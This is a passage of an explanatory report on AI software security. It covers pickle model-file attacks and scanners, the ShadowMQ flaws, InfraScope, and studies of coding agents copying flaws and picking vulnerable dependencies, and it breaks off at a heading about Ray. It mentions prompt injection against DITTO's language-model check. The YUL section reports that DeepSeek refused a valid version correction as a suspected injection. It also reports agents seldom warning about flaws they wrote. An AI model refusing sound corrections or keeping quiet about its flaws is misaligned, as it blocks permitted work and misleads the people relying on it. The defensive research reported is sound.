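Most model scanners are static, meaning they examine a file without loading it. A static scanner finds the pickle inside the model file, lists its instructions and identifies the functions they would import. It then compares their names with a denylist of forbidden functions, an allowlist of permitted ones, or both. A dynamic scanner loads the model in an isolated environment and monitors its requests to the operating system. This takes more computing power, and the scanner can miss behaviour that doesn't occur during the test.

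A denylist can't name every dangerous function, because Python programmers keep publishing new ones. Pradhan and colleagues cite more than a hundred packages in Python's public index that can run code. A function that looks harmless may also call a forbidden one indirectly. And a scanner may not find the pickle at all if the file is packaged in a way that PyTorch can open but the scanner can't. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on seven such example files, and none could scan any of them.

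Allowlists have a different weakness because they check a function's name, not the code behind it. Pradhan and colleagues exploited this in an attack that evaded scanners 63% of the time. They report that it also got past PyTorch's restricted mode. Scanner developers can add each new trick to their lists, as they did after earlier attacks, but users remain exposed until they do.

False alarms are a bigger everyday problem. Qin and colleagues ran the same three scanners on 706 files that they had inspected by hand and judged harmless:

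| Scanner | Type of list | Files it could scan | False alarms among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Both | 697 | 25.4% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | nearly all | 99.6% |
| ModelScan | Denylist | about 70% | 4.2% |

The scanners raise so many false alarms because the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Many image-recognition models in the YOLO family need a general-purpose Python function to rebuild the model. The function looks up part of an object by name, and an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous. In the sample of new models, Hugging Face had labelled 21 files "unsafe", and Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in any of them. Another 2,998, a third of the files with a scan result, were labelled "caution".

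These rates matter because malicious files are rare. Pradhan and colleagues mention an earlier search of about 760,000 models that found 91 malicious ones, or roughly 1 in 8,400. At that rate, a scanner with a 25.4% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 2,100 files for every malicious one. The true number is probably higher, since the search could count only those its detector recognised. But even if malicious files were ten times as common, there would be about 200 false alarms for each one, and few users would investigate them all.

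Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, to reduce this number. It simulates the pickle's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, traces how the file would use each suspicious function, and uses a language model to check whether that use fits the rebuilding of a model. On a test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it missed no attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. At that rate, the same calculation would give about 60 false alarms per malicious file. That is a large improvement, but they assembled the test set themselves and included attacks they had designed DITTO to catch. An attacker could also try prompt injection, because the language model reads text taken from the file.

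### Why restricted loaders get switched off

Unlike a scanner, which only warns users, a restricted loader blocks forbidden function calls, but it also rejects some harmless models. To measure this, Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and were able to analyse 1,426. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that PyTorch's default list doesn't allow. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The models needed only 36 different disallowed functions, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and transformers.

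Adding all 36 to the default list would let more models load but also give attackers more functions to use. Kellas and colleagues instead made a separate list for each library. Their tool, PickleBall, reads the library's source code, works out which classes and functions its models need, and blocks the rest. It stopped all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 201 of 252 harmless ones (79.8%). Of the 51 failures, 36 were YOLO models. PickleBall doesn't stop an attacker from combining permitted functions in harmful ways, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on it.

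Even a list made for one library rejected a fifth of the harmless models. The quickest solution for someone who needs one of those models is to turn the restriction off, as flair's developers did.

### Is pickle acceptable for trusted files?

Pickle has reasonable defenders. In *Pickle's nine flaws*, Batchelder says programmers should use it only if they accept its flaws, the first of which is insecurity, and should never load data they don't trust. Python's documentation also warns against loading untrusted data. For a team that saves its own model during training and reloads it the next day, pickle means less work. An attacker who can replace the saved file may also be able to change the team's programs, in which case a safer format would add little protection.

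The argument is weaker when many people can write to the same storage. As an example, mikaylagawarecki's announcement cites an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who attacked training on a large cluster by putting malicious code in saved models. The files never had to leave the company. Anyone with permission to save a model could also run code on the machines that loaded it, when they should only have been able to store numbers.

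For public files, "trusted" usually means that the publisher is well known or the model is popular. Anyone can upload to Hugging Face, and a good reputation doesn't protect an account from intruders. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how researchers used a malicious model to impersonate the safetensors conversion bot, which let them propose changes to other people's repositories and potentially replace the models in them. Hugging Face usually flags a suspicious file and leaves it online, so the person downloading it has to decide whether to trust it.

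Sometimes a program loads a model file that the server's owner did not choose. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in LLaMA-Factory, a tool for further training of existing models. The tool's web page accepted the location of a model file from the user and passed the file to torch.load without the restriction. A user could therefore make the server load an unsafe file, even if the owner had chosen only models they trusted.

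## How does the same flaw reappear in separate projects?

Developers repeat a known flaw in three main ways. They copy code that contains it, they make the same mistake in their own code because it follows the same design, or they block one code path to a dangerous operation and leave another open. Finding each kind of repeat requires a different search. For example, a tool that looks for copied text won't find a mistake that a developer made independently.

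A vulnerability variant is a flaw in one project that works the same way as a flaw disclosed in another. The original advisory names only the original project, so it does not warn users of the other project.

### Copied code: ShadowMQ

Large models often run as several processes, sometimes on several machines, and the inference server passes messages between them. Several servers use ZeroMQ, a messaging library, for this. Its Python version has a function, recv_pyobj(), that receives a message and uses pickle to rebuild the Python object inside it. A malicious message can therefore run code, just as a malicious model file can.

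Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, noticed this function in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. An attack on such a server works as follows:

1. The server opens a ZeroMQ socket (a connection point for messages) that other machines can reach, and doesn't check who connects.
2. The attacker connects and sends a pickle that contains a command.
3. The server calls recv_pyobj(), which passes the message to pickle.
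4. Pickle runs the command before the server can examine the resulting object.

Meta fixed its code in October 2024. Oligo then found the same combination of pickle and open sockets in five other inference servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

| Project | Evidence of copying | Maintainers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | – | Replaced pickle with JSON, a data-only text format (October 2024) |
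| vLLM | – | Switched the default to a newer engine without the flaw (May 2025) |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | – | Added message authentication (May 2025) |
| Modular Max Server | Borrowed logic from vLLM and SGLang | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format (June 2025) |
| SGLang | File header reads "Adapted from vLLM" | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Fork of vLLM | No fix when Oligo published |

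The evidence of copying is good for the last three projects but missing for the first three. The entry for Sarathi-Serve comes from SourcePulse's *sarathi-serve by microsoft*, which describes it as a fork, a copy of a whole project that other people then develop separately. The Hacker News calls Meta's flaw the root cause, but neither it nor Oligo shows that vLLM or NVIDIA took code from Meta. Their developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently, especially since its name doesn't indicate that it uses pickle and, according to Oligo, documentation rarely warns about it.

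Some projects responded without removing the faulty code. The Hacker News describes vLLM's flaw as avoided rather than fixed, because anyone who switched back to the old engine would still be vulnerable. NVIDIA's servers now check an authentication code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. This blocks senders who don't have the key, but anyone who has it could still send a malicious pickle.

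Seven months passed between Meta's fix and the responses from vLLM and NVIDIA. That gap doesn't measure how long the flaw took to reappear, because some of the flawed code may be older than Meta's fix. However, vLLM's developers did repeat the pattern within their own project. OSV's *GHSA-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025), published in March, describes a message queue in vLLM 0.6.2 that passed data from a socket straight to pickle. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-42* (2025), published in April, describes pickle over unsecured ZeroMQ sockets in vLLM's connection to another system, Mooncake. That flaw first appeared in version 0.6.5, so the developers added it when the project already contained a similar one. Oligo's vLLM disclosure followed in May.

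The maintainers' fixes and the CVE records confirm that the flaws Oligo described existed, although its article ends by promoting its product. Its claims about how many systems were exposed need more caution. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet and says that some clearly belonged to working inference servers. It identified them by the bytes that any ZeroMQ socket sends when a connection opens, so the count doesn't measure how many of the programs behind them use pickle. The flaw also didn't affect every installation. GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability* reports that Modular's flaw affects only servers running with a particular experimental option.

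### SGLang and Sarathi-Serve since then

SGLang's problems continued through 2026. Between March and July, eight new CVE records described ways to make it load untrusted data with pickle or with dill, a similar library. Four of these involve network sockets, as in ShadowMQ:

- On 12 March, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosures, published two. One was in the module for generating images and other media, and the other was in a system that divides work between machines. Orca Security published an account of them when the latest version, 0.5.9, had no fix. Version 0.5.10 fixed both.
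- On 18 May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) added another socket in the same media module. CERT/CC had notified the maintainers on 2 April and received no response.
- On 16 July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) added one in a backup system, and called it "structurally similar" to two of the flaws from May.

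All four require an optional feature, so many SGLang servers were probably not open to these attacks.

On 30 July, CERT/CC disclosed six more SGLang flaws, two of which involve pickle problems also seen in model files. SGLang's restricted loader blocked a list of dangerous functions, but the list was incomplete, so an attacker could bypass the loader. Elsewhere, SGLang could fall back to calling torch.load with weights_only set to False. CERT/CC knew of no patches at the time. The maintainers had started to replace pickle with msgpack, and users could already turn pickle off for internal messages, but it was on by default.

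Little later information is available. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected by the torch.load flaw. Action1's *CVE-2026-14890* announces a patch for the backup-system flaw, whereas CERT/CC had found none in July. A fix may have come out between the two reports, but Action1 sells patching software, so its claim needs confirmation from SGLang's maintainers.

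Sarathi-Serve, which Microsoft's *Sarathi-Serve* calls a research prototype, shows even less sign of a repair. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a set of repository statistics from October 2026, lists one code change in the past year and a last update on 8 January. That change could have been a fix, but nothing in the statistics suggests it was. The project also pins PyTorch 2.2.2, which has the torch.load flaw that PyTorch fixed in 2.6. Sarathi-Serve has 68 forks on GitHub, and each would need its own repair.

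### The same design, written separately

The ShadowMQ pattern turned up again in LMDeploy, another inference server, 21 months after Meta's fix. *CVE-2026-76850*, from the security vendor HOL, describes how the server used recv_pyobj() to exchange messages with other machines. It checked each message's type only after pickle had loaded the message, by which point malicious code in it could already have run.

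LMDeploy's flaw differs from the earlier ones in how the malicious message arrives. An attacker sends an ordinary web request containing the address of a machine they control, and LMDeploy connects to that machine and loads whatever it sends back. Authenticating the ZeroMQ connection would not help, because the attacker chooses the machine that the server authenticates to. A user reported the flaw publicly on 29 July 2026, and the maintainers replaced pickle with JSON in version 0.16.0, released on 19 August. HOL gives no evidence that LMDeploy's developers copied the code.

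To study how common such similarities are, Dong and colleagues collected 688 GitHub repositories of reusable software for building and running AI systems. Developers created 124 of these in 2023, 262 in 2025 and 148 in the first three months of 2026. Many of the 688 do the same jobs. For example, of seven popular frameworks for training models, six can resume from saved checkpoints and six connect to vLLM. The researchers inferred these features from file and folder names, so they are only a rough guide to how similar the programs are.

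They also gathered 251 vulnerabilities disclosed since the start of 2024. For 232 of them, public sources explained how an attacker could trigger the flaw. The researchers grouped these by the type of flaw and the job of the code that contained it. Four patterns stood out across projects:

| Pattern | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
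| Ways around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Making a server fetch an address chosen by the attacker | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe deserialization while loading a model | 9 | 5 |

Together these make up 49 of the 232 vulnerabilities, or 21%. This shows that projects with similar functions have similar flaws. Developers did not necessarily ignore a known fix, because some of the flaws may have existed before anyone disclosed the first of their type. All 251 come from 18 projects. The other 670 repositories may be safer, or researchers may not have examined them as closely.

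The same flaw can look quite different in code, as it does in LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two training tools with similar web pages. LLaMA-Factory's page lets users make the server load an unsafe adapter file, which holds a small set of extra weights that modifies a model. A chain of function calls passes the file's location from the page to torch.load, without the weights_only restriction.

In ms-swift, the web page builds a text command that includes the location and has the operating system run it. The command starts a new program, which eventually calls torch.load, also without the restriction, though both projects could have turned it on. In both projects, an attacker can put a malicious pickle online, enter its location, and run code on the server. A programmer comparing the two files could easily miss the connection.

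### Repairs that leave another route open

Langflow, the agent-building tool, had two separate flaws that led to the same call to exec(), a Python function that runs text as code. The earlier one, CVE-2025-3248, was in a code-checking endpoint (an address where a server accepts one kind of request). Anyone could send it Python code without logging in, and the server would run it.

The later vulnerability, CVE-2026-33017, was in an endpoint for public flows, which are applications that a Langflow user has opened to visitors. According to the advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News, a visitor's request could include a flow definition in an optional field called "data", and the server would use that definition instead of the one saved in its database. A definition can contain Python code, which the server passed to exec() without a sandbox.

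Aviral Srivastava, who reported the later flaw in February 2026, pointed out that Langflow couldn't fix it by requiring a login, because public flows have to work without one. He proposed removing the "data" field from the public endpoint so that visitors could run only what the owner had saved. The advisory came out on 17 March, and attackers tried to exploit the flaw within 20 hours.

The fix for CVE-2025-3248 may have been complete for the affected endpoint, but it did not make exec() safe for other parts of the program that passed outside data to it.

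The same flaw can also reappear within one project that has many parallel modules. LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to stored documents, has a separate module for each database it supports. In these modules, Dong and colleagues counted more than 17 variants of SQL injection, a type of flaw in which outside text changes a database command. The Couchbase and DuckDB modules, for example, both inserted a document's identifier directly into a command to delete records, so an attacker who controlled the identifier could alter the command. Repairing the Couchbase module does not fix the DuckDB module, even though the same project maintains both.

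In OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the recurring problem was that commands could do things its check missed. OpenClaw compared commands with a list of approved ones before running them. A disclosed flaw let an attacker hide a second command inside double quotes. The check missed it, but the shell, the program that executes commands, ran it. Dong and colleagues then found that an approved script could carry an extra option that made the shell load an attacker's file first. A fix that looked only for hidden commands inside quotes would not have stopped this.

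### Why scanners miss these flaws

Most dependency scanners compare the names and versions of installed packages with vulnerability records. A scanner therefore won't match vLLM's record to SGLang, even if SGLang contains the same file. It can warn SGLang's users only after somebody finds the copy and publishes a record for SGLang. When The Hacker News listed the ShadowMQ identifiers, neither SGLang nor Sarathi-Serve had one. In Langflow's case, a scanner could correctly report CVE-2025-3248 as fixed while the public endpoint remained open.

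Oligo found that developers had copied some files almost line for line. Tools that compare code are designed to recognise such copies, but they are much less useful for ms-swift, whose developers wrote different code with the same flaw.

Another approach is to search for dangerous functions such as torch.load or recv_pyobj(), regardless of the surrounding code. This finds every direct call, including harmless ones, so someone still has to check whether an outsider can control the data. Software can help by tracing function calls from the web page to the dangerous function. In ms-swift, though, the tracing stops where the program passes a text command to the operating system, because no function call links the code that issues the command to the code that it runs.

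### Searching from a known flaw

Dong and colleagues built a tool, InfraScope, to look for flaws that work in the same way even when the code is different. It starts from one disclosed vulnerability and uses language-model agents to search other repositories:

1. An agent describes how the known flaw works, including where the attacker's data enters, what the program does with it and which check is missing.
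2. The tool sorts the files of another repository by function, such as model loading or web interface, and maps which parts call each other.
3. An agent reads the parts that do the same job as the flawed code, then the parts that directly call them or that they call, and then the rest. It keeps a record of what it has read and ruled out.
4. Another agent checks each suspected flaw and, where possible, tries an attack in an isolated container.

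The researchers tested it with 8 known vulnerabilities and 20 repositories. They compared it with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and with Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter the results of a conventional code search. They judged by hand which reports were correct.

| Tool | Flaws reported | Correct | Share of 69 known flaws found | Text processed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
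| InfraScope | 31 | 24 | 35% | 52 million |
| Claude Code | 64 | 25 | 36% | 384 million |
| Vulnhalla | 26 | 10 | 14% | 15 million |

InfraScope saves maintainers a lot of checking because 77% of its reports were correct, compared with 39% of Claude Code's, but it did not find more flaws. The 69 flaws in the table are only those on the researchers' combined list, and the repositories may contain others.

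The LLaMA-Factory flaw was the most productive starting point, leading to 12 of the correct findings, in ms-swift, BentoML and Megatron-Bridge. This supports the idea that unsafe model loading recurs across projects. However, the researchers deliberately chose vulnerabilities from projects with similar counterparts, so the results don't show how often a random disclosure would have variants elsewhere.

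InfraScope missed 45 flaws, mostly because it stopped before reaching the relevant files. The researchers had limited it to three rounds of inspection per repository. In GPT-SoVITS, a speech-generation tool with many similar web forms, it found the flaws it had missed after eight rounds, at about three times the cost. The tests used DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, and a stronger model might need fewer rounds.

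The 7 wrong reports mostly involved code that could run a dangerous operation, but only for someone entitled to run it. One concerned a notebook program whose purpose is to run its user's code. Even when an attack worked in a container, people still had to decide whether the behaviour was a flaw. Including its work on OpenClaw, the team reported more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities. By the time the paper came out, maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them, and 4 had CVE identifiers.

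## Do AI coding tools carry known flaws into new software?

They do, though how often depends heavily on the task. A coding tool can repeat a type of flaw that was common in its training data. A coding agent, which reads a repository, edits it and runs commands, can also copy a flaw from that repository. Either can choose an old version of a dependency that has disclosed vulnerabilities.

A flaw repeated from training data or nearby code adds to the repetition delay, because the remedy was known before the tool wrote the flaw. An old dependency version adds to the adoption delay, because the new project starts without a fixed release that already exists.

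### Flaws learned in training

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) summarises several studies of code written by language models. In one study, by Yan and colleagues, models produced vulnerable code at rates between 9.8% and 42.1%. Another, by Chong and colleagues, compared C programs written by people with those written by GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. An automated check found 11.2% more security issues in the model's answers to programming puzzles than in people's, and 7.1% more in its implementations of standard algorithms. The model often left out bounds checks, which ensure that data fits in the memory reserved for it.

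The models behind these figures may also have learned the safe pattern, but left out the check because nobody asked for it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They added one sentence to a programming task, asking the agent to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. All three agents they tested this way then wrote substantially more secure programs, even though the repository contained no other code to learn from.

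### Flaws copied from the repository

Human developers copy flawed code, as SGLang's developers did from vLLM. Sun and colleagues tested whether coding agents do the same by giving them identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the rest of the code was.

Each task in the first set of 96 was to build a new web application. The set covered 24 applications, each in four combinations of programming language and framework. Each task had three versions. In two of them, the repository already held up to five finished applications, which the new one didn't need in order to work. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished application, with flaws of seven well-known types, including SQL injection and weak password protection. In the third version of the task, the repository had no other applications.

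The second set consisted of 20 pairs of tasks in five established C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart-card software OpenSC. The researchers removed code that had once contained a memory flaw and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one task of each pair than in the other. In one OpenSC task, the similar code was in a file for another type of card. The agent copied that file's bounds check when it was present and wrote no check when the researchers had removed it.

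The main measure was the secure pass rate, the share of attempts that were both correct and secure:

secure pass rate = E_t E_y [ pass(y) × Π_v sec_v(y) ]

In this formula, t is a task and y is one attempt at it. The value of pass(y) is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. For each type of flaw v that the task could produce, sec_v(y) is 0 if a test attack reveals the flaw and 1 otherwise. Π multiplies these values, so an attempt scores 1 only if it works and withstands every attack. E_t and E_y average the scores over tasks and attempts. If seven of ten attempts work and four of those seven withstand every attack, the rate is 40%.

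The agents ran on Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and GLM 5.3 from Z.ai. For the C and C++ tasks, the researchers added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With no instructions about security or existing code, the results were as follows:

| Tasks | Comparison | Average difference in secure pass rate | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | Insecure neighbours against none | −3.4 points | −2.1 to −4.5 |
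| Web applications | Secure neighbours against none | +4.4 points | +1.4 to +9.0 |
| C and C++ projects | Insecure similar code against secure | −35.4 points | −25 to −49 |

A fall of 3.4 percentage points for a single agent is about 10 of 288 attempts, which could be chance. But all three agents got worse with insecure neighbours and better with secure ones. Both effects grew when the researchers told the agents to follow the existing style and raised the number of neighbours from one to five.

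The C and C++ result is too large to be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 91% with secure code nearby and 42% with insecure code. Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap is wider here because the agent had to read the surrounding code to complete the task, whereas in the web tasks it could ignore the neighbouring applications. The C and C++ tasks had no version without similar code, so the 35.4-point gap combines the harm from bad examples with the benefit of good ones. In the web tasks, the benefit was slightly larger than the harm.

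The researchers also chose these 20 tasks because the repository contained similar code to copy. They started with 1,507 past vulnerabilities and kept the 804 whose fix changed a single function. An automated search found similar code elsewhere in the project for 253 of those. They reviewed about 50 of the 253 by hand and kept 20. If the reviewed cases were typical, roughly one in eight single-function flaws would qualify, so the average effect across everyday programming is probably much smaller than 35 points.

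The tests for these tasks were also fairly weak. An attempt passed if the project compiled and did not crash on one input known to trigger the original flaw. A passing attempt could still contain a different flaw or fail to match the description.

### What instructions and reviews change

Sun and colleagues repeated the C and C++ tasks with three other instructions:

| Instruction | Gap between secure and insecure context, across five agents |
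|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the repository's structure and code style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful not to bring in bugs from existing code, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

Asking an agent to match the existing style increased copying. The warnings reduced copying but did not stop it. With the general security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every attempt when the similar code was secure, but in only 68% of attempts when that code was insecure.

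In the web tasks, the warning about existing bugs brought Claude Opus 5 back to the rate it had without neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours for all three. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, not just the bad parts.

After the C and C++ tasks, the researchers asked three of the agents to check their flawed code for bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases, ranging from 64.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 75.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 had warned about the flaw in the final message of only 11.8% of its flawed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. The other three models never did.

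A review step might therefore catch many copied flaws, but the 69.9% doesn't show how well it would work in practice. The researchers questioned only agents whose code was flawed, so they couldn't measure how often agents would report flaws in sound code. They also didn't test whether the agents could fix the flaws they found.

When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed other code with a similar flaw. A model's explanation of its own output may be wrong, so the comparison between repositories is better evidence of copying.

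These projects are public, so the models may have seen the correct code in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to download the original source code in half of its attempts but failed because it had no internet access. An agent with access might have found and copied the repaired version.

### Why an earlier study found no clear effect

In an experiment for *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They showed six models from 2024 and 2025 one C or C++ function at a time and asked for a new function in the same programming style. They used 200 functions, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. A language model then judged whether the new function had the same type of flaw as the vulnerable example.

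The judge found the flaw in 45.4% of new functions after a repaired example and in 48.7% after a vulnerable one. The difference ranged from 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points across models and was not statistically significant for any of them. Wu and colleagues concluded that models resist reproducing vulnerabilities from a single example.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that their examples had less to do with the task. The main prompt asked for a function that solved a different problem in a different domain, so the original flaw may have had nowhere to recur. A flaw in a password check, for example, can't recur in a function that sorts a list. Sun and colleagues also found only small changes, in no consistent direction, when they used neighbouring applications whose flaws could not occur in the new one.

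But Wu and colleagues also tried more closely related tasks. In one prompt, they told the model to use exactly the same patterns as the example, including its error handling "or lack thereof". They report consistent results across prompts, although their table of rates doesn't list each prompt separately. If the results were consistent, relevance alone can't explain the difference between the studies.

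Wu and colleagues may also have missed an effect because of how they measured flaws. Sun and colleagues attacked the finished programs, while Wu and colleagues relied on a language model's judgement. In another experiment in the Wu paper, six models scored only 0.61 to 0.66 out of 1 at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. The judge had an easier task because it was given the type of flaw to look for, but errors would still have narrowed the measured gap. If it was right 65% of the time for both flawed and sound code, a true difference of 11 points would have appeared as 3.3 points.

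The study was also small. With 200 functions in each group, a test for one model would miss a true 10-point difference about half the time. The results therefore don't rule out the 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours in the web tasks, but they are harder to reconcile with the 35.4-point gap.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. On average, each model produced 47.8 flaws only after the vulnerable version of a function and 31.2 only after the repaired version. Wu and colleagues call this symmetrical, but the difference is 16.6 out of 200 functions, or 8.3 percentage points, whereas their table shows a difference of 3.3 points. If the paired counts are right, the vulnerable examples probably did have an effect.

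To settle the question, researchers would need to run one experiment using the same recent models and test attacks throughout. They would vary whether the flaw could occur in the new code, and whether the example was in the prompt or in a repository for the agent to find. For now, the evidence favours Sun and colleagues on tasks where an agent has similar code to work from, because they ran real attacks in their tests and their largest effect was very unlikely to be due to chance.

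### Old versions from memory

A model's training data ends on a certain date, called the training cut-off. Unless the model can look things up, its advice can't account for releases or vulnerability disclosures after that date, and it becomes more outdated the longer the model stays in use.

A model's cut-off only partly explains why it chooses vulnerable package versions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and asked them to state the version of each package they used. The chosen versions were typically 9 to 31 months older than the model's cut-off. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks where it stated versions included at least one version with a known CVE. In 72% to 91% of those cases, the CVE was public before the cut-off.

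All ten models favoured the same few risky releases. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the training data, which probably arises because older releases have had more time to appear in tutorials and answers. If so, a model with a later training cut-off would suggest newer releases, but still not current ones.

One example is version 41.0.3 of the cryptography package, which had seven known CVEs. It installs without an error, so a user who copies the code gets no warning. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version constraints from an outside source substantially reduced vulnerable choices.

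### Versions chosen in real projects

The rate in real projects is much lower. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. They counted a version as vulnerable if someone had disclosed a flaw in it before the pull request.

| | Coding agents | People |
|---|---|---|
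| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable version chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Patched version available at the time | 86.58% of those | 83.31% of those |
| Major upgrade needed to reach it | 36.8% of those | 12.9% of those |
| Vulnerabilities fixed minus introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

The two results don't conflict. The 2.46% is a share of individual dependency changes, while Wang and colleagues counted whole tasks, each of which might use several packages. Their models also had to answer from memory, and the study included CVEs that became public after the cut-off.

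Agents chose a vulnerable version about 1.5 times as often as people did. Their choices also needed a major upgrade almost three times as often, which may matter more because a major upgrade can break the program, giving its owner a reason to put it off. However, 23.3% of the vulnerabilities in people's choices were rated critical, compared with 12.0% for agents.

The comparison doesn't show that a person would have chosen better on the same task. Singla and colleagues say they don't know whether agents and people were doing similar work. The work seems to have differed, since human pull requests contained 9.6 dependency changes on average, compared with 1.6 for agents. Some people may have been doing large clean-ups, which would explain why they fixed so many more vulnerabilities. The study came out in January 2026, so its agents were older than those Sun and colleagues tested.

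### Stale versions and a registry check

Newer agents can look up the current version, but they don't always do it. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 tasks, three times each, without mentioning dependencies. They call a version stale if it isn't the newest stable release. Of the runs in which the agent used the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose a stale version in 29% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. The rate varied widely with the source of the package:

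| Source of the package | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated steps for testing and building code) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

For Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly used an installation command that finds the newest release automatically. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents wrote a version from memory every time. For example, they specified version 4 of a common action when the newest release was 7.0.1. For Maven, Opus checked the registry (the public index of packages and releases) in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14.

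YUL is a program that makes this check compulsory:

1. It intercepts the agent's change to a dependency file, or its installation command, before the change takes effect.
2. It looks up the newest release of each package in the registry.
3. If a version is stale or the package doesn't exist, it blocks the change and sends the agent the correct version or asks for a real package.
4. The agent tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt in the same way.

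With YUL installed, Opus moved to the newest release in 39 of 42 stale runs (93%), and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54 (96%). In two of the five failures, YUL did not recognise an unusual way of declaring a dependency. In another, Opus kept an old version for compatibility.

DeepSeek caused the other two by rejecting the correction as a possible prompt injection. In one run, it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist", presumably because that version came out after its training cut-off. DeepSeek raised similar suspicions in 11 runs, but sometimes accepted the new version after checking it. Opus never raised them, probably because its software labels such messages as coming from a trusted check. The training cut-off can therefore make a model distrust a correction as well as choose an old version.

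### Why stale does not mean vulnerable

An older release may have no known flaws, and many projects still repair older release lines. In GitHub Actions, the agents asked for a label such as "v4", which normally points to the newest version 4 release, so they would automatically receive any security fix in that line. All 60 of these runs still count as stale. Excluding them lowers the stale rates to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

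The newest release isn't necessarily safe. Flowise 3.0.6, for example, still had critical flaws. A new release can also introduce flaws. If YUL makes an agent pin today's newest release, that pin will become outdated too unless somebody updates it.

Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier finding that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. Outdated dependencies are a useful warning sign, although teams that don't update them may also neglect security in other ways. Sharma and colleagues didn't report how many of the outdated versions had known vulnerabilities, so their 29% and 39% can't be compared with the 2.46% in real pull requests.

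Some of the old versions were also deliberate choices. Both agents chose an old release of the Kotlin programming language because the task required software that newer releases don't support. An AI project might similarly stay on PyTorch 2.5.1 to support old models.

### How far this applies to AI software

None of these experiments tested AI software separately. FFmpeg and OpenSC are ordinary programs, the web applications were artificial, and the dependency studies covered popular packages and repositories of many kinds. Developers of AI software use these coding tools too, so the same risks probably apply, but the size of the effect could differ.

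Copying from the repository is probably the greater risk for AI software, because many AI projects contain parallel modules. As with the card files in OpenSC, the obvious examples for an agent adding another database to LlamaIndex would be the existing modules, which contain repeated SQL injection flaws. Whether coding agents wrote any of those flaws is unknown.

The findings on old versions are less worrying for AI projects written in Python. Agents that used Python's installation tools chose no stale versions in 44 runs, while models that specified Python package versions from memory often chose vulnerable ones. Copying code with version numbers from a chatbot into a notebook is therefore probably riskier than having an agent install the packages.

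## What happens when a flaw is called intended behaviour or has no complete fix?

The usual sequence of report, fix and update needs a maintainer who agrees that a flaw exists and knows how to remove it. If the maintainer disagrees, there is no fixed version to install. With prompt injection, developers agree that the problem exists but can't remove it completely. In both cases T(fix) has no date, and the people who run the software have to protect it in other ways, such as isolating it from the network or limiting what it can do.

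### Why Ray's maintainer rejected the report

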